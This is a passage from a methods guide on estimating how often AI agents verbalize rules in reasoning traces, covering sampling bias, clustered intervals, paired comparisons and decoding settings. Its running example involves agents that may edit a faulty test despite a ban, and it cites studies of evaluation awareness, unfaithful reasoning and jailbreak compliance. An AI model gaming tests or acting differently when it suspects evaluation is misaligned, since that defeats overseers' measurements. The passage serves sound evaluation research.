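Larsen's advice suits majority labels because most requests get mostly one kind of response, so a few samples usually show which label is most common. But a rare statement is never the majority label. In the running example, the majority label on all 40 prompts is "doesn't state the ban". A single sample would match that label every time on the 28 prompts where the model never states the ban and 80% of the time on the other 12, for an overall agreement of 94%. By this standard, one sample per prompt looks slightly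 more reliable than it did for refusals, but it would barely help identify the 12 prompts with a 20% rate.

If a model verbalizes norm recognition in fewer than half of its responses to a prompt, taking more samples makes a majority label of "no" more likely. When the true rate is 20%, the majority label is "no" 90% of the time with three samples and almost always with 25. Recording the count instead of the label avoids this problem, but three samples are still far too few. The chance that at least one of them verbalizes recognition is 49% when the true rate is 20%, 14% when it is 5%, and 3% when it is 1%. With ten samples, the chance is still only 40% at a true rate of 5% and 10% at a true rate of 1%.

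### Stopping at the first statement

It is tempting to rerun a prompt until the agent states the ban and then move on. That is a sensible way to find out whether the agent can make the statement, but it produces a badly inflated rate. If the first statement appears in sample $N$ and the researcher reports $1/N$, the average result is

$$\frac{-p \ln p}{1-p},$$

which is 40% when the true rate is 20%, and 26% when it is 10%. Early successes cause this. One prompt in five with a true rate of 20% yields a statement on the first run, and the researcher records 100%.

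The usual intervals fail too, because they assume that the researcher fixed $n$ in advance. After one statement in one sample, the Wilson interval is 21% to 100%. If the true rate is 20%, a fifth of such experiments end this way, so the interval misses the true rate in at least a fifth of them. A milder form of the same mistake is to draw ten more samples only for the prompts that have not yet produced a statement.

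The simplest remedy is to choose the number of samples beforehand and draw them all. A team that needs to save money can instead decide beforehand to stop at the $r$-th statement, where $r$ is at least 2, and report $(r-1)/(N-1)$, where $N$ is the number of samples drawn. This estimate is correct on average. Confidence sequences remain valid however often the researcher checks the results, but they are wider than an interval for a fixed number of samples.

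### Picking out the prompts that gave a statement

A similar bias arises when a team samples many prompts but reports the rate only for those that produced a statement. Suppose, unlike in the running example, that all 40 prompts had a true rate of 2%. With 25 samples each, about 16 of them would produce at least one statement by chance, and their average observed rate would be 5%. The other 24 would produce none in 600 traces, and the team would estimate their rate as below 0.5% using the rule of three. Both figures would be wrong, and together they would falsely suggest that there are two kinds of prompt.

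Larsen makes a selection of this kind when estimating how many attempts an attacker would need to get a model to comply. The median is only two attempts, but the calculation covers just the 454 pairs of model and request, out of 3,504, in which at least one of the 20 responses complied. Every pair in that group therefore has an observed compliance rate of at least 5%. Pairs with a true rate of 1% are mostly excluded, and the few that remain have observed rates at least five times too high.

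In the running example, the differences between prompts can't all be luck. If every prompt had a rate of 6%, about 8 or 9 of the 40 would have produced no statements, but 28 did. However, the team selected the 12 flagged prompts based on their results, so the 20% rate it observed on them may be too high. The team can check this by running each of the 12 another 25 times and estimating their rates from the new samples alone.

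## Intervals when samples come from many prompts

The team's estimate that agents state the ban in 6% of traces is based on 1,000 traces from only 40 prompts. Traces from the same prompt share a task, a faulty test and a wording of the ban, so they tend to be more alike than traces from different prompts. If agents stated the ban in either all or none of each prompt's traces, one trace per prompt would be enough to predict the rest, and the team would in effect have 40 observations. If every prompt had the same rate, it would have 1,000. The effective number is somewhere in between, and the lower it is, the wider the interval around the 6% should be.

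### Variance between and within prompts

Suppose a team draws $m$ prompts at random from the kind it wants to describe and samples each one $n$ times. A second team doing the same would draw different prompts, and would also get different traces from any prompt the two had in common. Let $\sigma_b^2$ be the variance of the prompt-level rates (between prompts), and $\sigma_w^2$ the average of $p(x)(1-p(x))$, which is the variance of a single yes-or-no sample (within prompts). The variance of the estimated population rate is then

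$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{mn}.$$

More prompts reduce both terms, while more samples per prompt reduce only the second.

In the running example, still assuming the judge's flags are correct, 12 prompts have an observed rate of 20% and 28 have a rate of 0%. The average variance within prompts is 0.050. The 40 observed rates have a variance of 0.0086, but part of that comes from chance variation in the 25 samples per prompt. Subtracting this part, $0.050/25$, leaves a variance between prompts of 0.0066.

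The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, is the share of the total variance that lies between prompts:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_w^2} = \frac{0.0066}{0.0566} \approx 0.12.$$

It determines the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance that 1,000 independent traces would give:

$$\text{design effect} = 1 + (n-1)\rho = 1 + 24 \times 0.117 \approx 3.8.$$

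If the team ignores clustering, its standard error is $\sqrt{0.06 \times 0.94/1{,}000}$, or 0.75 percentage points, and its 95% interval is 4.5% to 7.5%. Accounting for clustering multiplies the standard error by the square root of 3.8, which raises it to 1.5 points and widens the interval to 3.1% to 8.9%. The 1,000 traces estimate the population rate about as precisely as 260 independent traces would.

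If the team only wants to know how often agents state the ban on these 40 prompts, the choice of prompts adds no error. The standard error is then 0.7 points, and the narrow interval is nearly right. The team needs the wider interval to draw conclusions about tasks it did not write.

### More prompts or more samples

The table shows what the team could expect from 1,000 traces divided in other ways, if the variances stayed the same. The last column gives the Wilson interval for a prompt where a fifth of the samples state the ban.

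| Prompts × samples | Design effect | Standard error of the population rate | Interval for one prompt at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 100 | 12.6 | 2.7 points | 13% to 29% |
| 40 × 25 | 3.8 | 1.5 points | 9% to 39% |
| 200 × 5 | 1.5 | 0.9 points | 4% to 62% |
| 1,000 × 1 | 1.0 | 0.75 points | none possible |

A team estimating a population rate should therefore add prompts, and sample the same prompt more often only when the claim is about that prompt. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives a similar result about adding prompts for a different quantity, showing that the variance is lowest with one response per prompt when the total number of responses is fixed.

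That result assumes that extra prompts cost nothing. If writing a prompt costs as much as $c$ samples, the best number of samples per prompt is $\sqrt{c(1-\rho)/\rho}$. At the team's correlation, this is about 9 when a prompt costs as much as 10 samples. The team's 25 samples per prompt would be best only if a prompt cost as much as about 80 samples. A pilot study also needs at least two samples per prompt, because it can't separate the two variances with only one.

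When the number of prompts is fixed, each extra sample per prompt helps less than the one before. With 40 prompts, the team's standard error would be 3.8 points with one sample each, 2.0 with five and 1.5 with 25, and no number of samples could bring it below 1.3. Miller gives a similar example, in which questions vary evenly in difficulty from impossible to trivial. Asking each question twice cuts the variance by a third and asking it four times cuts it by half, but repetition can't cut it by more than two-thirds.

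The limit depends on the correlation, which can be much higher than 0.12. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) reports values from 0.59 to 0.95 for repeated runs on a code benchmark, meaning that models tended to solve a given problem nearly always or nearly never. With 25 samples per prompt, those values would give design effects of 15 to 24.

A team that runs out of prompts can still reword the ones it has. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance on MMLU, so its planning method used its budget on new questions first. When no new questions were left, the method reworded the prompt, while a strategy that only added questions stopped reducing its error.

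### Clustered standard errors and the cluster bootstrap

A clustered standard error can be computed directly from the data, without first estimating $\rho$. When every prompt has the same number of samples, it is the standard deviation of the prompt averages divided by the square root of the number of prompts. For the team, this is 9.3 points divided by $\sqrt{40}$, or 1.5 points again.

Miller recommends clustered standard errors for evaluations in which several questions share a passage or are translations of one another. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error for an Anthropic model was 3.05 times the naive one. The ratio was 1.88 on mathematics problems translated into ten languages, but 1.10 on another reading test, RACE-H. Researchers therefore can't tell from the design alone how much clustering will increase the standard error.

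The cluster bootstrap estimates the interval by resampling whole prompts. The team draws 40 prompts from its 40 with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and keeps all 25 traces each time a prompt is drawn. It computes the rate and repeats the process a few thousand times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of those rates give an interval of 3.5% to 9.0%. Resampling individual traces instead would reproduce the naive interval.

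Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* to study a behavior close to norm verbalization. They gave models information about a user's preferences and measured how often the trace contained a stated decision to tailor the answer to those preferences. They ran 50 prompts from each of 100 scenarios with three random seeds, so up to 150 of a model's transcripts shared a scenario. They resampled whole scenarios because treating the transcripts as independent would "overstate precision".

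Both methods break down when there are few clusters, and like their simpler versions they give an interval of zero width when no trace contains a statement. In simulated evaluations with at most 100 results, Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors gave intervals that contained the true rate too rarely. The only method that worked at every size was a Bayesian one based on the beta-binomial model, which treats the prompt-level rates as draws from a beta distribution:

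$$p(x) \sim \text{Beta}\bigl(d\theta,\; d(1-\theta)\bigr), \qquad k \mid p(x) \sim \text{Binomial}\bigl(n, p(x)\bigr).$$

Here $\theta$ is the population rate, and $d$ controls how close the prompt-level rates are to it. The intraclass correlation in this model is $1/(d+1)$, so the team's 0.12 corresponds to a $d$ of about 7.5. Bowyer and colleagues' prior for $d$ favors small values and puts a probability of less than one in a thousand on a correlation of 0.12 or less. Anyone who expects a low correlation should use a broader prior, especially with few prompts, when the prior has the most influence.

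Clustering also affects the correction for the judge's errors. The team took its judge's error rates from an earlier set of 220 traces and, assuming the 1,000 study traces were independent, got an interval of 0.3% to 7.0% for the corrected rate. Replacing $p(1-p)/n$ in that formula with the clustered variance widens the interval to 0% to 8.2%. The hand-labeled traces may be clustered as well. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) applies the design effect to classifiers tested on several texts by the same person, and a judge tested on several traces from the same prompt needs the same adjustment.

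### Prompts that share a scenario

Prompts can also come in clusters. Suppose, unlike in the running example, that the 40 prompts were ten versions each of four tasks, and that the 12 flagged prompts were all ten versions of one task and two of another. The four tasks would have rates of 20%, 4%, 0% and 0%. The average would still be 6%, but the standard error would be 4.8 points, and that standard error would itself be unreliable because it is estimated from only four tasks.

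*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured this effect on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school mathematics problems with many variants of each template. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, the standard deviation of a small model's score was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when the draw had ten variants of each of ten templates. With ten templates, naive intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time, and intervals from a bootstrap over templates contained it 85% of the time.

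On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 code repositories, the correlation within a repository was only about 0.04. Even so, the bootstrap intervals contained the true score only 53% of the time when 40 tasks came from two repositories, and never when they came from one, because resampling a single repository always returns the same repository.

Qiu corrects for this by estimating the correlation from other data, such as a pilot study or earlier results on the same benchmark, and widening the naive interval by a factor of the square root of the design effect. On the concentrated designs, this raised coverage to between 93% and 98%. The correction worked less well for the chance of at least one success in 16 attempts, where coverage was as low as 76%. A norm study that reports the chance of at least one statement in $k$ samples could have the same problem.

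Hint tests have this structure too. Young attached six hints to each of 498 questions, all pointing to the same wrong answer, and ran them on twelve models. The 10,276 traces in which a text hint changed the answer average about 21 per question. Young's tables of rates have no intervals, and any added later should be computed by resampling questions. Those intervals would still leave out uncertainty from the hints' wording. All 2,034 expert-opinion cases use one template about a Stanford professor, so we can't tell from them how much the rate would change with another expert or another phrase.

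Some of the variance between prompts comes from the mix of prompt types in the sample, and a team can remove that part by fixing the mix in advance. Qiu tried this on a set of mathematics problems. Naive intervals contained the true score 58% of the time when each draw took its problems from a random selection of subjects and difficulty levels, and 99% of the time when every draw had the same mix.

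The mix of prompts can affect an estimate more than sampling error does. Donnelly and colleagues measured how often Qwen3.5-27B's traces attributed a testing purpose to the user on 16 sets of prompts, and the rate ranged from 0% to 29.5%. Four of the sets were versions of one safety benchmark. The rate was 13.0% on the original requests, 29.5% when the requests included attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, and 1.0% on each of the other two versions, one of which used multiple-choice questions. An average over sets this different means little unless readers know the proportion of each set in the mix.

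### Comparing two models

Suppose the team runs a newer agent on the same 40 prompts, 25 times each. The newer agent states the ban in 10 of 25 traces on 8 of the 12 flagged prompts, in 5 of 25 on the other 4, and never on the remaining 28. Its overall rate is 10%, with an interval of 4.9% to 15.1%, which overlaps the older agent's 3.1% to 8.9%. If the team treats the two estimates as independent, the interval for the difference is −1.8 to 9.8 points. Because that interval includes zero, the newer agent might seem no different from the older one.

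But both agents state the ban on the same prompts, so much of the uncertainty about which prompts the team happened to write affects both rates equally. The team should subtract the older agent's rate from the newer one's on each prompt and compute the standard error from the 40 differences:

$$d_i = \hat p_{\text{new}}(x_i) - \hat p_{\text{old}}(x_i), \qquad SE = \frac{\text{standard deviation of the } d_i}{\sqrt{m}}.$$

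The differences are 20 points on 8 prompts and zero on the other 32. Their mean is 4 points with a standard error of 1.3, so the interval is 1.5 to 6.5 points and excludes zero. The gain from pairing depends on how strongly the two models' rates correlate across prompts. A bootstrap keeps the pairing if it uses the same resampled prompts for both models, as Gema and colleagues do with their scenarios.

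Pairing also makes extra samples more valuable, because it removes the variance between prompts and leaves the variance within them. In Miller's example with 198 questions, taking 10 samples per question instead of 1 lowers the smallest difference a paired comparison can reliably detect from 13.2 points to 7.5.

Comparing many models produces false differences by chance. Twelve models make 66 pairs, and about three of these would differ significantly at the 5% level even if all twelve models had the same true rate. The Holm correction guards against this by adjusting the p-values (the probability of a difference at least as large if there were no true difference). It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of comparisons, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on, stopping at the first result above 5%. The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict and limits the expected share of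 false findings among those reported.

Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, compared the published MMLU scores of nine models, applying the Holm correction across all 36 pairs. Three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking were not significant, although all three would have been significant in a simple two-sample test of the same scores. The benchmark has 14,042 questions, far more than any study of norm verbalization is likely to have. Chandrahas had only the overall scores, so the test was unpaired, and a paired test might have confirmed some of those gaps.

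### The rise from OLMo 3 to OLMo 3.1

Goodfire, an AI interpretability company, and the UK AI Security Institute found that verbalized evaluation awareness nearly doubled from OLMo-3-32B-Think to OLMo-3.1-32B-Think. The two open models share their training data and differ only in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning. Across the models in that study, about 3% to 6% of traces verbalized awareness.

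Researchers who later traced the rise through training used 444 prompts from five safety benchmarks and sampled each prompt 8 times, which gave 3,552 traces per checkpoint (a saved version of the model). Most benchmarks contributed 100 prompts, or 800 traces. The researchers put the effective sample size for each point on their graphs at about 200. This implies a design effect of about 4 and an intraclass correlation of about 0.4, well above the running example's.

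For example, if measured awareness rose from 3% to 6% on one benchmark, the naive interval for the increase would be 1 to 5 points. With an effective sample of 200, it would be −1 to 7 points, so an unpaired comparison on a single benchmark wouldn't be enough to show that awareness had risen. If the same design effect held for all 444 prompts together, the interval would be 1.1 to 4.9 points, which would show a rise but leave its size uncertain. Pairing by prompt would probably narrow the interval.

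In the follow-up, rates rose by a factor of 2 to 2.5 on Fortress, one of the five benchmarks, and by a factor of about 1.5 on average. Fortress also had the lowest rates, and a ratio is least stable when the starting rate is small. An increase of one percentage point doubles a rate of 1% but raises a rate of 10% by only a tenth. It is safer to report the difference in percentage points, with its interval, next to any ratio.

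Heidari and colleagues' honesty test provides some independent support. The share of Olmo3-32B's outputs that scored above 0 for awareness rose from 3.8% before reinforcement learning to 6.1% after it. None of these intervals accounts for randomness in training, because each compares particular checkpoints. A second run of the same training might have produced a larger or smaller rise.

### What published designs can estimate

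Heidari and colleagues sampled 1,000 prompts three times each, which suits estimating a population rate. Even if all three samples of a prompt always agreed, the design effect would be at most 3, so a reader can bound the sampling error without knowing the correlation. Their paper gives no intervals. For the five models with enough positive scores, the table adds naive intervals and the widest intervals that clustering could produce.

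| Model | Scored above 0 | Naive interval | Widest interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo3-32B | 6.1% | 5.2% to 7.0% | 4.6% to 7.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.4% | 4.6% to 6.2% | 4.0% to 6.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 5.3% | 4.5% to 6.1% | 3.9% to 6.7% |
| Olmo3-7B | 3.2% | 2.6% to 3.9% | 2.1% to 4.3% |
| Gemma4-31B | 1.3% | 0.9% to 1.7% | 0.6% to 2.0% |

The Wilson interval for Nemotron3-49B's rate of 0.17% is 0.07% to 0.39%. Even in the worst case, chance could not easily explain the gap between the two Olmo models, but it could easily explain Olmo3-32B's lead over the two Qwen models, unless a paired analysis shows otherwise.

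On a single prompt, though, one positive output in three is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 6% to 79%.

Macar and colleagues made the opposite choice and ran each résumé prompt 100 times. That is enough to estimate a rate near 50% on a given prompt to within about 10 percentage points. But they selected the eight prompts because the answers to them varied, so these prompts can't give a rate for résumés in general, however many samples each one gets.

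*AM-Bench* has 25 samples on each of 35 scenarios, nearly the same design as the running example. This is enough to give a rough estimate of the rate for a single scenario and to compare models by pairing scenarios. The 875 traces per model are much weaker evidence about workplace agents in general. At a within-scenario correlation of 0.4, they would be worth about 80 independent traces.

Young ran each question once with each hint, using greedy decoding, so even the average over the 498 questions applies only to greedy traces. If a model acknowledged the professor on one question but not on another, the two questions' acknowledgment rates under ordinary sampling might be very different or almost the same.

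## How temperature and other decoding settings move the rate

The team in the running example could change its 6% rate just by sampling at a different temperature, with the same agents and prompts. A prompt-level rate describes a model under particular decoding settings, and for rare statements those settings may affect the rate a great deal.

### Temperature, greedy decoding and top-p

At each step, the model gives every token $i$ in its vocabulary a score $z_i$. The software divides the scores by the temperature $T$ and converts them into probabilities with the softmax function:

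$$P_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

At temperature $T = 1$, sampling uses the model's own probabilities. Lower temperatures shift probability toward already likely tokens, and higher temperatures spread it more evenly. As $T$ approaches 0, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1, which gives greedy decoding.

The ratio between two tokens' probabilities at temperature $T$ is their ratio at temperature 1 raised to the power $1/T$. If "So" is six times as likely as "But" at temperature 1, it is about 20 times as likely at 0.6 and about 390 times as likely at 0.3.

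Top-p sampling ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest group at the top whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, and draws only from that group. With a top-p of 0.95, it discards roughly the last 5% of the probability at every step. A related setting, top-k, keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens.

Small changes in probability at each step compound over a trace. Suppose a model makes 100 two-way choices in a row at temperature 1, and takes its preferred option with 90% probability each time. The chance that it takes the preferred option all 100 times is about 0.003%. At temperature 0.6, the probability per choice rises only to 97.5%, but the chance of taking the preferred option every time rises to 8%.

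### A toy trace

Suppose an agent's trace has 20 sentence breaks, and at each one the agent either mentions the rule, with a probability of 3% at temperature 1, or carries on with its task. The probability that a trace mentions the rule is then $1 - 0.97^{20}$, or 46%. At temperature 0.6, the probability at each break falls to 0.3%, and only 6% of traces mention the rule. Under greedy decoding no traces mention it, because carrying on is always more probable. A top-p of 0.95 also eliminates every mention, because carrying on accounts for 97% of the probability.

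Greedy decoding can also overstate a rate. Suppose instead that the agent will state the rule in its last sentence unless it stops earlier to make the edit, which it does with a probability of 3% at each of the 20 breaks. The table shows both cases.

| Setting | Rule is the unlikely turn | Rule is where the likely path leads |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1.5 | 85% | 15% |
| Temperature 1 | 46% | 54% |
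| Temperature 0.6 | 6% | 94% |
| Greedy, or temperature 1 with top-p 0.95 | 0% | 100% |

Top-p also creates a sharp threshold. With a top-p of 0.95 at temperature 1, raising the chance of turning to the rule at each break from 4.9% to 5.1% raises the rate from zero to 65%.

If the team had sampled at temperature 1 and its 12 flagged prompts worked like the first case, sampling at 0.6 would have reduced the rate on those prompts from 20% to about 1%. The judge would then have flagged about 3 traces out of 1,000 instead of 60.

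A real model has more options than the toy case's single two-way choice per sentence. It can begin a remark about the rule with "But", "Wait", "However" or many other tokens, and may need several unlikely tokens in a row to complete it. The chance of a remark also varies along the trace and depends on what the model has already written. The toy case shows how a modest change in temperature could move a rate by a factor of eight, but we can't use it to predict the size of the effect for any actual model.

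### What one greedy run per prompt measures

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at each step, though the resulting trace may not be the most probable one overall. A single greedy run per prompt shows whether that trace verbalizes norm recognition, and averaging over prompts gives the share of prompts for which it does. The population rate is a different quantity because it averages the probability, for each prompt, that a sampled trace contains such a statement.

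If the agents in the running example never state the ban on the 28 prompts without flags, one greedy run on each of the 40 prompts could give any share of runs stating the ban from 0% to 30%, depending on how many of the 12 flagged prompts have a greedy path that states it. We can't tell from a prompt's 20% rate whether its greedy path states the ban, because the other 80% of the probability is divided among a huge number of different traces.

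Some researchers lower the temperature to make their results less noisy. Miller advises against this unless the aim is to study the model at the lower temperature. In one of Miller's examples, a model answers true-or-false questions in one token, and its chance of answering correctly at temperature 1 is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. At temperature 0, every chance above one-half becomes 1 and every chance below it becomes 0, so the variance between questions triples from 1/12 to 1/4. With one answer per question, the total variance is 1/4 at either temperature, but at temperature 0 all of it is between questions, so repeated sampling can no longer reduce it.

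In the second example, the chance of a correct answer ranges from 1/3 to 1 across questions. Lowering the temperature to 0 raises the average score from 2/3 to 3/4, so it gives a biased estimate of the score at temperature 1. It also makes the variance between questions about five times as large. A norm study that switched to greedy decoding to narrow its interval would risk the same kind of bias, and for a rare statement the estimated rate could fall to zero.

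### What experiments have found

No published study seems to have varied the temperature and counted how often traces mention hints, tests or norms. The closest evidence is in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, where d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) counted another uncommon kind of statement, in which a model abandons its approach partway through a problem. A trace counted only if it contained a cue such as "wait" and GPT-4o, as judge, found a real change of method after the cue. They ran DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o eight times per problem at five temperatures, on 500 mathematics problems and 130 cryptic crossword clues. The table gives the share of traces with a change of approach.

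| Model and task | 0 | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, mathematics | 4.7% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 4.9% | 5.1% |
| GPT-4o, mathematics | 4.4% | 2.0% | 2.2% | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek R1, crosswords | 1.5% | 1.6% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.8% |
| GPT-4o, crosswords | 6.6% | 6.3% | 6.4% | 7.3% | 3.0% |

DeepSeek R1's rate on mathematics hardly changed. GPT-4o's rates changed, but without a steady trend. Its largest change on mathematics was between temperatures 0 and 0.05, which should produce almost the same traces, so the cause was probably something other than temperature, possibly chance. At temperature 0, the eight runs of a problem are nearly identical, so 4,000 traces may provide little more information than 500 independent ones. With 500 independent traces at each setting, the intervals would be 2.9% to 6.6% and 1.1% to 3.7%, which overlap.

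The same researchers also trained a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and sampled it at four temperatures with a top-p of 0.95. Their totals imply that it changed approach in 2.4% of crossword traces at temperature 0.7, compared with an average of 0.8% at the three lower temperatures. The rate was lower at 0.7 on mathematics (2.2% against 2.8%) and sliding-block puzzles (11.4% against 15.3%). The crossword difference comes from only 130 clues, but the mixed results fit the toy case, in which the effect of temperature depends on whether the statement lies on the likely path.

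A flat result such as DeepSeek R1's would also appear if the service running the model had ignored the temperature setting. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), which compared traces at temperatures 0.1 and 0.7, includes a check for this. Of the 246 problems with a complete trace at both temperatures, only 2.8% had traces of the same length in tokens, so the setting had taken effect.

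In tests of refusals, responses to the same prompt were labeled less consistently at higher temperature. Larsen counted a harmful request as flipped if its five responses at one temperature didn't all get the same label. Averaged over the four models, 7.8% of requests flipped at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.0. The increase ranged from 6 points for Qwen3-8B to 18 for Llama 3.1 8B. A single response from Llama matched the majority label 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.0.

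More flips don't imply a higher or lower average rate, however. Full compliance was least common at temperature 1.0, at 3.0% of responses, although Larsen suspects that the higher temperature made some responses too incoherent to count as compliance. The flips suggest that some prompts that always or never produce a norm statement at lower temperatures will sometimes produce one at higher temperatures.

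Averages can be far more stable than this. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for pairs of opposite questions, such as "Is X larger than Y?" and "Is Y larger than X?", to which a model tends to give contradictory answers. GPT-4o-mini contradicted itself on 13.1% of pairs at temperature 0.3, 13.7% at 0.7 and 12.7% at 1.0, largely on the same types of question. But each result combines ten responses per question and reflects a strong tendency toward one answer, which temperature rarely reverses.

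In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) also found that the ranking of models stayed largely the same across temperatures. The models answered questions about cultural values by choosing between two defensible courses of action, and eleven of them did so at two temperatures. The ranking was also largely stable across languages, topics and assigned roles.

The same may not hold for rare statements, for two reasons. First, models can keep the same ranking even if every model's rate falls by a factor of ten. Second, the effects of temperature tend to cancel across a set of two-way choices. If a model chooses one option 30% of the time on one question and 70% on another, a temperature of 0.6 changes these rates to about 20% and 80%, and the average stays at 50%. But when a statement is unlikely on every prompt, lowering the temperature lowers its rate on all of them, so the average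 falls too.

*ClosureBench* (2026) shows that stable average accuracy can hide large changes. It tests reasoning about when a model may treat an unstated fact as false. Between temperatures 0 and 1, overall accuracy changed by less than one point for four models. On a stricter measure covering cases where the assumption switches, DeepSeek Flash lost 9.6 points and DeepSeek Pro lost 16.3.

A simple, direct test of how temperature affects norm verbalization would be for the team to repeat its 1,000 runs at a second temperature and compare the two rates prompt by prompt, as in a paired comparison of two agents. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) varies temperature on a much larger scale to study correct answers, with 1,024 traces per question at every temperature from 0.1 to 1.2 in steps of 0.1.

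### Loops, length limits and reasoning effort

Very low temperatures can also damage the trace. A model that always takes the most probable token may get stuck repeating a passage and run out of tokens before deciding whether to edit the tests. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) notes that developers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1 for reasoning models, partly to avoid such repetition.

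Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues (2026), in *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models*, measured how temperature affects looping in two models compressed to about 2 bits per parameter, with up to 32,000 tokens for each mathematics problem. In Qwen3-32B, switching from greedy decoding to a temperature of 0.6 reduced the share of traces with loops from 28.8% to 18.0%, and the share that hit the token limit from 26.2% to 13.2%. Qwen3-8B looped in at least 90% of traces at either setting. Compression this heavy itself causes loops, so temperature probably has a smaller effect in ordinary models.

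*Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* found almost no difference between temperatures of 0.7 and 0.1 in how often the token limit cut off traces (45.0% and 44.8%). About 225 problems had a cut-off trace at each temperature, and 195 of these were the same problems, which suggests that trace length depended mainly on the problem. However, a temperature of 0.1 isn't quite greedy decoding, and the limit was short enough to cut off traces that weren't looping.

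The token limit can change the rate at a fixed temperature. In the toy case, cutting every trace off after ten sentence breaks lowers the rate at temperature 1 from 46% to 26%. The rate falls more for statements that come late, such as an agent's remark just before it makes an edit. Alimaskina and colleagues compared limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 32,000 tokens on difficult science questions. The uncompressed Qwen3-32B became more accurate as the limit rose, while the compressed version mostly produced longer traces without better answers. The shorter limits had hidden much of the compressed model's repetition. A norm study should therefore report its token limit and the share of traces that reached it.

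Some models have a reasoning effort setting that controls how much they reason before they answer. If more effort doubled the toy trace to 40 sentence breaks and left the 3% chance unchanged, the rate would rise to 70%. In practice, the chance per sentence may change too. An agent could use the extra tokens to check its instructions, or use them all on the faulty test.

The effects of effort and token limits are easy to confuse, because a model that reasons for longer is more likely to reach the limit. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026), which studies how well models imitate survey respondents, avoided this problem when it varied effort by raising the limit to 16,384 tokens for GPT-5.4 nano and 7,168 for gpt-oss-20b. It kept temperature and top-p at their defaults. A study of norm verbalization could vary effort in the same way.

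### Prompt layout, compression and provider

The text around a task belongs in the same record as the decoding settings because it can also change the rate. In a study of user preferences, Gema and colleagues put information about the user either in the user's message or in a tool's output. Models treated the interaction as an evaluation in 2.7% of traces when the information was in the user's message and 0.9% when it was in the tool's output. The difference was under 4 percentage points for 13 of the 15 models but nearly 9 for Kimi K2.6 and Inkling.

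The system prompt, which a developer places before the user's message, could have a similar effect. A model may comment more on a ban on editing tests when the ban is its only instruction than when it is one of sixty. A team that wants to describe a deployed agent should therefore use that agent's full system prompt, including any request that the agent explain its reasoning.

Quantization, which stores a model's parameters with fewer bits so that it runs faster or on cheaper hardware, can also affect the reasoning trace. Alimaskina and colleagues found that the 2-bit version of Qwen3-8B properly ended its reasoning in only 23.6% of runs on a set of mathematics problems. The 4-bit versions they tested did so in at least 99.9% of runs across several benchmarks and lost 1 to 4 points of accuracy. Moderate compression seems to leave the form of the trace intact, but the researchers did not check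 whether it changes what the trace mentions.

Two companies that host the same open-weight model may use different levels of compression, token limits and default temperatures, so a rate for "Qwen3-32B" is incomplete without the name of the provider or, for a team that runs the model itself, the exact version of the model files.

### Why temperature 0 still gives varying traces

The same prompt often produces different traces under greedy decoding, even though greedy decoding involves no random draw. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) attributes this mainly to changes in server load.

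Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to $10^{20}$ and then subtracting $10^{20}$ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting $10^{20}$ from $10^{20}$ first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch, which depends on traffic, affects how the software splits up and orders its additions. The model's scores can therefore differ very slightly from one run to the next. If two tokens are almost tied, a tiny difference can reverse their ranking, and from that token on the traces may have little in common.

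A language model server would give the same output if it processed exactly the same batch, but a user can't control what else is in the batch. Many engineers had attributed the variation in output to parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, which Thinking Machines Lab shows plays no part in ordinary use.

Didenko and colleagues recount a test in which Thinking Machines Lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different outputs. When the lab replaced the relevant routines with versions whose results don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 outputs were identical. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding this approach to SGLang, a program for running open-weight models. Didenko and colleagues say the approach reduces processing speed by roughly a third, and that commercial services don't guarantee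 identical outputs.

This variation also explains some, but not all, of the flips that Larsen found at temperature 0. At least 9 of the 81 flips for Qwen 2.5 happened only because the judge changed its label.

A team that runs a prompt 25 times at temperature 0 may therefore get several different traces. The differences come from near-ties and server traffic rather than the model's probabilities, so the runs don't count as 25 samples at any temperature. An agent that would state the ban in 20% of traces at temperature 1 might state it in all 25 of these runs, in none, or in some number that changes with the time of day.

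### Which settings to use

The studies in this field have used very different settings. The table lists several whose results bear on verbalization.

| Study | What it measured | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Young | Hint acknowledgment | Greedy, one run per question and hint |
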